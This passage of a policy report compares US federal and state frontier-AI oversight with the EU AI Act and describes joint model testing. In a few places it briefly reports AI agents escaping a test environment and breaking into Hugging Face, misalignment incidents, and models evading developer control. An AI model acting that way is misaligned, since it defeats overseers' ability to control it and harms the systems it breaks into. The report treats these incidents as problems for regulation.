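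Instability is probably a bigger problem for a foreign partner than the budget. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman then became acting director while also running the centre's parent institute (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

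The White House has also been taking closer control of CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials will move there and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought the change might bring it more influence and money. Both could be right, in which case the results of the AI Office's testing partner would reach the president sooner but other governments less often.

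### Commerce, State and the agencies that enforce existing law

Unlike CAISI, the Commerce Department can control exports, and it used this power in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models temporarily. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among people close to the president, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was apparently not the most influential of them. An assurance from his department about European access would therefore be much more reliable if the White House agreed to it in writing. The department also has a commercial reason to keep access predictable for European customers, because it wants to sell American AI abroad. MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption* describes the centre that the department opened in San Francisco in March to run an export programme.

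The State Department's role is mainly procedural. US law requires other agencies to consult the Secretary of State before they conclude an international agreement, so a binding text on AI would have to go through the department. But the department has no authority over AI developers, and none of the Force's four leaders comes from it. European diplomats who negotiated only with the State Department might get an agreement that the people in charge of AI policy had never supported.

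The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company publicly promises safety controls and doesn't have them, the FTC can treat the promise as deception, which could give even the voluntary Accord some legal force. A 2006 law, the US SAFE WEB Act, also lets the FTC share investigative material with foreign enforcement agencies and gather evidence for them. But the foreign case must concern conduct similar to what American consumer law prohibits, and a model's escape from a test environment may not qualify. In 2020 Congress extended the Act only until September 2027. Since Ferguson also helps lead the Force, the FTC is unlikely to pursue a case that the White House opposes.

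The Justice Department handles criminal cases. On 5 November it announced its own AI task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as the department's main contact with the Force. The task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions, including those against foreign states and companies that misuse AI. It also advises on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", so prosecutors might welcome European evidence about a hacking case and still argue against European rules.

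### The case for leaving developers in charge

The administration defends voluntary oversight as a deliberate choice. On the day of the Accord, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In an interview summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said that companies are responsible for vetting their products before release and that product-liability law already applies to them. He said auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He also argued that slowing American development would not stop America's rivals.

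This view has some merit. No federal law required developers to hand over unreleased models for those 40 evaluations, and the AI Office could not compel access to any model until August 2026. Voluntary arrangements can also change faster than statutes, which matters because a benchmark can go out of date within months.

The government has promised verification, but the Associated Press notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the Accord. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if companies evaluate themselves or hire others to do it. Lee and Hedlin, in Delo, want an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay the auditors, because a company that hires its own auditor can replace one it dislikes. Falling back on existing law also has problems, since product-liability and anti-hacking laws were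 not written with AI models in mind, according to legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

Clayton's own comparison also supports the critics' case. According to Hindustan Times, he expects oversight to develop through dialogue and points to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. But when the Federal Reserve talks to a bank about its risks, both sides know that the Fed can inspect the bank and order changes. No federal agency has those powers over an AI developer.

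The voluntary approach works better for testing than for reporting failures. A developer gains something from a government test, such as free expert advice and some political cover, but much less from promptly reporting an embarrassing failure. The Force's leaders seem to have noticed this, since they have already had to warn companies about late notification.

### Whom to ask for what

| Request from Brussels | First counterpart | Main limit |
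|---|---|---|
| Compare test methods or discuss a technical finding | CAISSI | The White House may restrict what it shares |
| Pass on an urgent warning about a model | Super Intelligence Force | Its term ends on 12 February 2027 unless Wiles extends it |
| Pursue a company over false safety claims | FTC | The conduct must resemble what US consumer law prohibits |
| Pursue people who use AI for hacking or fraud | Justice Department | It helps with crimes, not with breaches of the AI Act |
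| Get notice before the US restricts exports of a model | Commerce Department | The White House can overrule it |
| Conclude a formal agreement | State Department | It needs the support of the president's AI officials |
| Get a promise not to retaliate against EU enforcement | White House | The president can withdraw it at any time |

The AI Office should have a second contact for urgent warnings besides the Force, and Cairncross is a sensible choice. He helps run the working group on the Accord, has a role in the June order and co-manages CAISSI. Congress created his office, so it will still exist if the Force closes in February, even if someone else holds the job.

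## What the Congress elected in November 2026 can and cannot add

The executive branch's promises on frontier AI are fragile because no act of Congress supports them. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats, whose leaders want binding AI safety rules, won both chambers of Congress. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, by the Associated Press count in The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The Republicans will hold at least 173, and three races were still open in late November. The Democrats will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including two held by senators who caucus with the party, according to Hanson (2026) in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and President Trump stays in office until January 2029.

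### How much AI mattered to voters

AI was an issue in the campaign, but probably not the deciding one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Other polls point to prices and to Trump himself. In Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026), most voters appear to blame the administration for high costs, and about seven in ten said Congress was doing too little to check the president. The exit polls in CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* also show that voters who thought the economy was bad chose Democrats.

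NBC's figure also combines AI with data centres, and much of the anger was about the data centres. *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that voters in ten states approved moves towards moratoriums on new ones. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A senator who won on electricity bills has a reason to be tough on AI companies, but not necessarily to require the safety tests that the EU's AI Office cares about. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) finds no single Democratic mandate on AI. Still, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation in an October survey cited by National Law Review.

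### What the main proposals would require

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington state is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so her ideas will have a good chance of a hearing. National Law Review summarises her framework of six principles, which calls for:

- enforceable safety standards, written by NIST;
- independent audits before a model's release;
- mandatory incident reports.

The AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Cantwell's principles would go further by requiring an outsider to do the evaluation, which the Act does not. Because NIST is the parent of CAISI, test methods that American and European scientists now discuss informally could also become part of a legal duty in the US. But Congress can't vote on these principles until someone turns them into a bill.

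The FRONTIER Act is already a bill, written by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Trahan is now reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

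The incident reports would closely resemble those under the AI Act. The Act has no separate duty on self-improvement, though developers must assess the risk of losing control of a model. The AI Office is following the subject. According to Uuk, its review of recent developments for the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November included the automation of AI research.

The AI Kill Switch Act also has backing from both parties. It is one of several proposals to require a "kill switch", a reliable way to shut down a dangerous system. The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk do not mention such a mechanism. The Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from the market or recall it, but that would have done little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI. A working off switch might have stopped them.

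Trahan's other proposal, the CLAIM Act, is only a discussion draft. It would create a federal right to sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do. If an AI agent hacked a company's servers, for example, the company could presumably sue the agent's developer. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, provides for fines on developers but gives victims no claim for damages, because the EU leaves compensation to other laws.

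Without waiting for a statute on incidents, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety and misalignment incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a developer that fails to make them risks a fine. The American request has a clearer deadline but no penalty, and Congress could not order a company to fix anything. The request could still be useful to Europeans, because a company that has told Congress about an incident would find it hard to withhold it from the AI Office.

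### How many Republicans a bill would need

A bill needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and it takes 60 votes to overcome it. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two thirds of each chamber vote to override him. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

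| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators is not many, and some of the party's voters want regulation. The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* mentions a group led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, that supports mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models. Trahan can pass her bill in the House without Obernolte, but having him as a Republican co-author would make it much easier for four Republican senators to support.

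Overriding a veto is much harder. A quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and more than a sixth of those in the House would have to vote against a president of their own party. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," Trump told the New York Times after the election, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). He added that he was open to good ideas.

The Democrats don't all agree with each other either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to curb the development of "super intelligence", while Representative Scott Peters finds the debate "pretty populist" (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). House Democrats can lose 41 votes and still pass a bill. In the Senate, the party needs another Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no.

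One way round the filibuster is reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. It covers only certain changes to spending, revenue and the debt limit, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains, so Congress could perhaps use it to tax data centres, but not to require tests of a model. The Democrats could also abolish the filibuster, but Trump could still veto any bill passed either way.

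So a law on frontier AI almost certainly needs Trump's signature. The best evidence that he might give it came on 3 December, when he signed a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, calls this a rare case of Trump choosing to work with Democrats. The law also restricts the AI industry a little, by requiring new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own supply. But Trump wanted the faster permits, and a bill that only imposed duties on AI developers would offer him much less.

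### Attaching AI rules to a bill that must pass

Congress can also put a provision into a large bill that the president is reluctant to veto, usually a government funding bill or the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The president would then have to reject the whole bill to stop that provision. Trump still vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

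The defence bill for 2027 shows both the attraction and the limits of this approach. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiators still working on a common text. In November, members of both parties tried to add tighter limits on selling AI chips to China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader who is likely to replace him, supported the idea.

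That bill belongs to the outgoing Congress, however. The new majority's first defence bill will be the one for 2028, which Congress will work on during 2027. Provisions on chips and China have an advantage in such a bill because they are plainly about national security. Supporters of a duty to report serious cyber incidents could make a similar case, but a full system of audits would be harder to include.

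National Law Review says many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and that chip controls and children's online safety have the best chance. It and WilmerHale both say a serious AI incident could change this. The forecast is reasonable, although the serious incidents of summer 2026 led to a voluntary accord rather than a law.

### What Congress can do without the president

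From January, Democrats will chair the committees and can hold hearings and issue subpoenas (orders to testify or hand over documents) without Trump's consent. WilmerHale expects them to ask AI developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also expects questions about CAISSI's changed mission, recent evaluations and loss of leaders and staff. In June, the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, so a hearing could be the only way for the AI Office to learn some of the results.

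Trump has already tried to limit this. On 20 November he ordered federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged (legally confidential), or risk losing their contracts. Lawyers cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* say the order does not override a subpoena. But it sets no deadline for the White House to review a request, so it could delay an investigation by months.

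According to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress*, the order allows the government to withhold privileged communications, not every record connected with a contract. A developer's log of what its agents did wrong should therefore remain available to Congress, but messages between the developer and the White House may not. Franzen cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started the talks that led to the White House Accord and circulated some of its language. Congress might want to see the messages from those talks, and the White House would have an argument for refusing.

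It isn't clear yet who in Congress will lead on AI. As of October, Jeffries had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House. On 1 December he lost the vote for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

In the meantime, European officials have one easy point of contact in the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed by more than two dozen House members from both parties. The caucus intends to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. It is an informal group and can't issue subpoenas, but it can respond to European officials the same day.

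Congress's control of spending is limited because the president has to sign spending bills. But he also needs Congress to pass them, so the Democrats can bargain. They could, for example, ask for a larger budget for CAISI or make some of the Commerce Department's money depend on publishing test results. The Senate can also reject the president's nominees for senior posts.

### Should Brussels work with Congress?

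After the election, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described Congress as a possible partner for talks on governing AI worldwide but warned that progress would be slow, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Javier Carbonell, an analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, is more cautious. "Europeans should not mistake electoral change for a return to transatlantic normality," he writes, as quoted by Echikson and Bologa. He points out that Trump keeps the veto and extensive powers over foreign policy, and that limits at home could even make him more active abroad.

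Carbonell is right about anything the EU needs in the next two years. Congress cannot negotiate with the EU on behalf of the United States, and the Senate votes on treaties only after a president has negotiated them. No committee chair can promise that CAISI will share a test result, or that the administration will not respond to a European fine with a tariff. The House Judiciary Committee may at least become less hostile. Its Republican majority held hearings on Europe's "threat" to American speech, while its Democrats argued that European governments have legitimate reasons to regulate illegal content.

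Von der Leyen's case is stronger over a longer period. An act of Congress is the best remedy for American commitments that lapse when the president changes. If the EU waits until a bill is nearly finished, it will be too late to suggest compatible definitions of an incident or a frontier model. Legislators can compare drafts without anyone's permission. In May, the German Marshall Fund took ten members of the European Parliament to Washington, northern Virginia and Boston to meet federal and state policymakers, and AI safety was one of the main topics.

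If the EU works only with Democrats in Congress, the White House may treat the AI Office as an ally of the opposition and give it less help. The bills also need Republican votes, so European visitors should meet Republicans such as Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran, a co-chair of the new caucus, as often as they meet Cantwell and Trahan.

They should also ask for measures that could avoid a veto. One is renewing the US SAFE WEB Act, which lets the FTC help foreign agencies, before it expires in September 2027. Renewal would impose no new duty on AI developers, so Trump would have little reason to object. Congress could use the same bill to make a small but lasting change in US law, allowing American agencies to share reports of AI incidents with the AI Office.

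## Aligning what developers must do under EU and US law

Congress may take years to pass a law on frontier AI, but three US states have already passed one. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three. European officials who want American and European duties to match can therefore start with these laws and the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act.

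### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The AI Act still applies to companies that sign, but the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and in January 2026 it still had not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

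*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU's code of practice. Companies could refuse, as Meta did, but there was some pressure to sign because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. xAI's choice is encouraging for cooperation with Washington because it suggests that a company can reject the EU's terms on copyright and still accept its terms on severe risks.

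### The duties compared

The table compares the EU's rules for models with systemic risk with the three state laws. The state figures come from the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

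| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |
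| Revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | As in California | As in California |
| Safety framework | Write it, follow it and give it to the AI Office | Write it, follow it and publish it | As in California | As in California |
| Risk assessment before release | Evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report to the AI Office | Publish a summary of risk assessments | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
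| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Whistleblowers | Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous channel | Nothing in the Act | As in California, with some additions |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

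**Coverage.** A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations falls under the EU's rules but none of the state laws. The state laws also divide developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, only larger developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

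The three state laws list, almost word for word, the same ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover. The developer must explain, for example, how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does when it finds one, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from using a model internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

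The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but none of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. A developer that writes and follows a weak framework has probably broken no rule, as long as the framework covers the ten topics and describes them honestly. The AI Act, however, requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can object that their measures are inadequate.

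**Risk assessment before release.** Signatories of the Code's safety chapter agree to assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the EU market and to give the AI Office a detailed report. US states mostly rely on public disclosure. By the day of release, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

The states have clearer rules than the EU on models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send a state agency (in California, the Office of Emergency Services) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Lawyers still dispute how far the AI Act covers unreleased models, so California officials may know more about them than EU officials do.

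*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly outside audit as the main way the Illinois law goes beyond those of California and New York. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

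The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and publication and whether its internal controls work, but doesn't have to test the model. Signatories to the Code, by contrast, agree to let qualified outsiders test the model unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. An Illinois audit and an evaluation under the Code would therefore complement each other, but neither could replace the other.

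**Whistleblowers.** California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. Both laws name the authorities an employee can go to, such as the state attorney general or a federal authority. Neither mentions foreign regulators, so an engineer in San Francisco would need legal advice before warning the EU's AI Office.

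**Penalties.** The state fines are small for a company of this size, although fines for several violations can add up. New York's legislature first passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, and the final text cut them to $1 million and $3 million. None of the three laws lets a state agency order a model off the market, a power the European Commission has.

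### One developer under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer had revenue of $600 million last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which it offers in the EU and in all three states. The model used 30 times the EU's threshold and three times the states', and the company's revenue is above $500 million. It therefore has the full set of duties everywhere:

- **EU:** It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.
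- **California:** It must publish a framework and a report on the model, send in summaries of internal risks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers.
- **New York, from January 2027:** It has the same duties except for whistleblowers, and it must file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs.
- **Illinois, from January 2027:** It must file a similar statement every year and has most of California's duties. The framework and the audit follow in 2028.

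The safety framework is the only document that could satisfy all four. The company would do best to write it for the Code, which covers more kinds of risk, and then check it against the states' ten topics. It should put the purely European commitments, such as those on manipulation, in a separate part. Otherwise, if the company broke one of them, a prosecutor in California might argue that it had also broken the framework that state law requires it to follow.

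A system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model, could also help them meet both EU and US reporting requirements at release. All three states accept one in place of a separate report if it contains the required information. With a confidential annex for the AI Office, the same text could form the basis of the report under the Code. Developers would still need separate documents for the Illinois audit and the ownership statements.

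Small changes to the example would change which rules apply. If the company's revenue fell to $450 million, most of its state duties would end the next year, but all its European ones would remain. If it had used 3 × 10^25 operations, only the EU's rules would apply. With revenue of $600 million, the company could be fined up to $18 million (3%) in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

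### How to align the duties without a federal law

US states have already shown that legislatures can align their rules without the federal government. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments of March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. Global Relay reports that Hochul spoke of a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. But New York's smaller fines suggest that legislators who want matching laws may find it easiest to match the weaker one.

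The easiest next step would be a **common template** for safety frameworks and model reports. The AI Office could draft it in the taskforce it chairs, where the Code's signatories work on applying the Code consistently. New York could then adopt the template without passing a new law, because its current one lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules on what developers report and publish. The template would also help the AI Office compare companies, which is hard when each describes its risks in its own way.

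From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the state's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It has to consider thresholds in international standards and comments from government bodies, so the Commission could also seek alignment by writing to it. The department must align with a federal definition where that fits the state law's purposes, but it doesn't have to align with EU law. The legislature would have to approve any change.

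**Shared standards** would be slower to develop but would reach further. All three state laws require developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their frameworks. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. If European standards bodies adopted an international text on testing frontier models, a developer could use the same work under both the AI Act and the state laws. The American side is again weaker, because a developer there only has to describe its approach and could give a standard very little weight.

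The most ambitious method is for **one regime to accept compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own**. California, New York and Illinois already have such clauses, but only for federal rules. California and New York would accept an equivalent federal duty to report incidents in place of their own. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole law if those rules also required independent audits.

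A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), extends the idea to Europe. A developer that had written a suitable safety protocol would count as complying with certain requirements if it agreed to follow the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, has no such clause, but state legislators could reuse SB 3444's wording without any agreement with the EU.

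The EU would find it harder to reciprocate. The AI Office could treat an Illinois audit as evidence that a company follows its own procedures, and it could ask the company for the unredacted report, which the law requires the company to keep. But it could not drop its own review of the model on that basis. A certificate covering the model itself would be more useful. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed something close to this. Private bodies would certify AI models under state supervision, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. The AI Office would want to know who supervises the certifiers and whether developers could shop around for a lenient one.

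### Where alignment fails

The two sides define risk differently, and no template can fix that. In all three states, a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have caused the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
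- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The AI Act's systemic risks include severe effects on fundamental rights and harmful manipulation. The risk that a model could sway an election would be a European concern but fall outside the American definition of catastrophic risk. The same is true of the risk of a cyberattack that cost European hospitals $200 million but injured nobody. A developer could therefore truthfully tell California that its model posed no catastrophic risk and still have to give the AI Office a plan for reducing systemic risks.

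This is a good reason to align the duties only where the definitions overlap, on weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. These are also the dangers the Trump administration takes most seriously. The EU would lose nothing, since it could keep its own rules on manipulation and fundamental rights. Trying to persuade American legislators to adopt the European list would probably delay everything else.

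Alignment also can't make companies' claims more reliable. Most of the duties on both sides require developers to write documents about themselves, and even whether a model meets the computation threshold depends on the developer's own count. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That seems fair, but no developer has to undergo an audit before 2028, and the company will still choose and pay its auditor.

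The third gap is in enforcement. If a developer ignored a shared template, the Commission could use its powers under the AI Act, while an American attorney general would have to sue for a much smaller sum. Companies would have good reason to put the European version first, which could strengthen the American complaint that Brussels regulates the world.

### The federal campaign against state laws

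Working with the states carries a political risk because President Trump wants to limit their power over AI. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created the task force that challenges state AI laws in court. According to Government Technology, the order also puts states that resist at risk of losing federal broadband funding.

The argument for a single national rule is reasonable. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, and a company that must follow dozens of different laws pays lawyers with money it could have spent on safety. The EU itself adopted one regulation for 27 countries instead of leaving each to write its own. But the three main state laws on frontier AI are similar enough that the cost of following all of them is modest, and the administration has no binding federal rule to replace them.

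The order has not stopped states from passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling. National Law Review considers preemption by Congress far less likely since the Democrats won both chambers, and expects state laws to remain the baseline for companies. A later Congress could still displace SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it.

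The courts are harder to predict. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. This makes it harder to argue that California may not regulate a national industry. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, because the reports amounted to compelled speech. A developer could use the same argument against a requirement to publish a safety framework. Reports on the risk of a mass-casualty attack are probably easier to defend than reports on political speech, but a court could still block the requirement.

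### What a state may agree with the EU

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. They also need Congress's consent for an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power, although courts have applied this rule mainly to agreements that increase a state's power at the expense of the federal government.

The closest precedent is a 2019 lawsuit in which the first Trump administration sued California over an agreement with Quebec that linked their carbon markets. A federal district court ruled for California in 2020, so even detailed technical cooperation with a foreign government can survive a legal challenge. But that ruling does not bind other courts, and the lawsuit alone took up months of officials' time.

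Courts can also overturn state laws that interfere with the president's foreign policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe in the Nazi era, because the law conflicted with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries. The administration could not easily use this ruling against SB 53, which regulates developers for California's own reasons. It would have a better case against a state that promised to help the EU enforce the AI Act, particularly if the president had agreed to something different with Brussels.

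The safest arrangement is therefore for each side to act under its own law. A state can adopt a template that the AI Office also uses, or use its own statute to accept compliance with the Code. Officials can compare drafts and public audit reports without signing an agreement. Any written understanding should state that it is not binding and that either side can leave at any time.

Sharing confidential information is harder. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government and to state bodies, but does not mention foreign bodies. New York's law allows its office to share incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments with "other governmental entities". That wording might include the EU's AI Office, but a cautious official would want the state's lawyers to confirm it first.

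Both sides have shown interest. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In December 2025, after state lawmakers from Utah, Virginia and Massachusetts visited Paris and Brussels, the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* recommended a regular dialogue between European and state legislators, beginning with children's safety and uses of AI that both sides consider unacceptable. It also proposed a shared public collection of audit and transparency reports.

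The dialogue on frontier AI should include the officials who administer state laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as legislators. These officials pass one part of the domestic oversight test because they can find out how developers handle severe risks. They are weaker on the other part because they can punish a company for breaking its promises but usually not for promising too little. New York's new office is the best place to start. It can write rules and charge developers for its costs, and it can begin work in January 2027 with no established forms of its own to defend.

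## Testing advanced models together

The state laws rely mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. To check such a document, someone outside the company has to test the model. CAISI tests models for the US government, and the AI Office is learning to do the same for the EU. The two could test models together without a treaty or matching laws.

### How a joint evaluation works

In a joint evaluation, two or more laboratories test the same model in the same way and compare what they find. They have to:

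1. get access to the same version of the model, with the developer's safeguards either on or off for everyone;
2. agree on the tasks and the settings;
3. run the tests separately;
4. compare the results and explain any differences;
5. decide what to share with each other and what to publish.

The most detailed example is a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, organised by an international network of government AI institutes and described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. In the part on cybersecurity, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models through two public collections of hacking exercises. Because the models were open, the institutes did not have to negotiate with a developer.

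All three laboratories began with the same settings. They gave a model ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, and fixed the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. These settings can greatly change a result. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

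The laboratories then found that one model became less accurate at higher temperatures, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test machines had also occurred in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, which may have made the models look less capable than they were.

Officials can find such faults only by reading the transcripts, the records of each step an agent took. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. A test that checks only the booking would miss the mistake. Testers in the July exercise also tried using two AI models to judge transcripts on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The models' judgments differed from those of human reviewers in about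 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. Joint testing therefore still takes a lot of skilled people's time.

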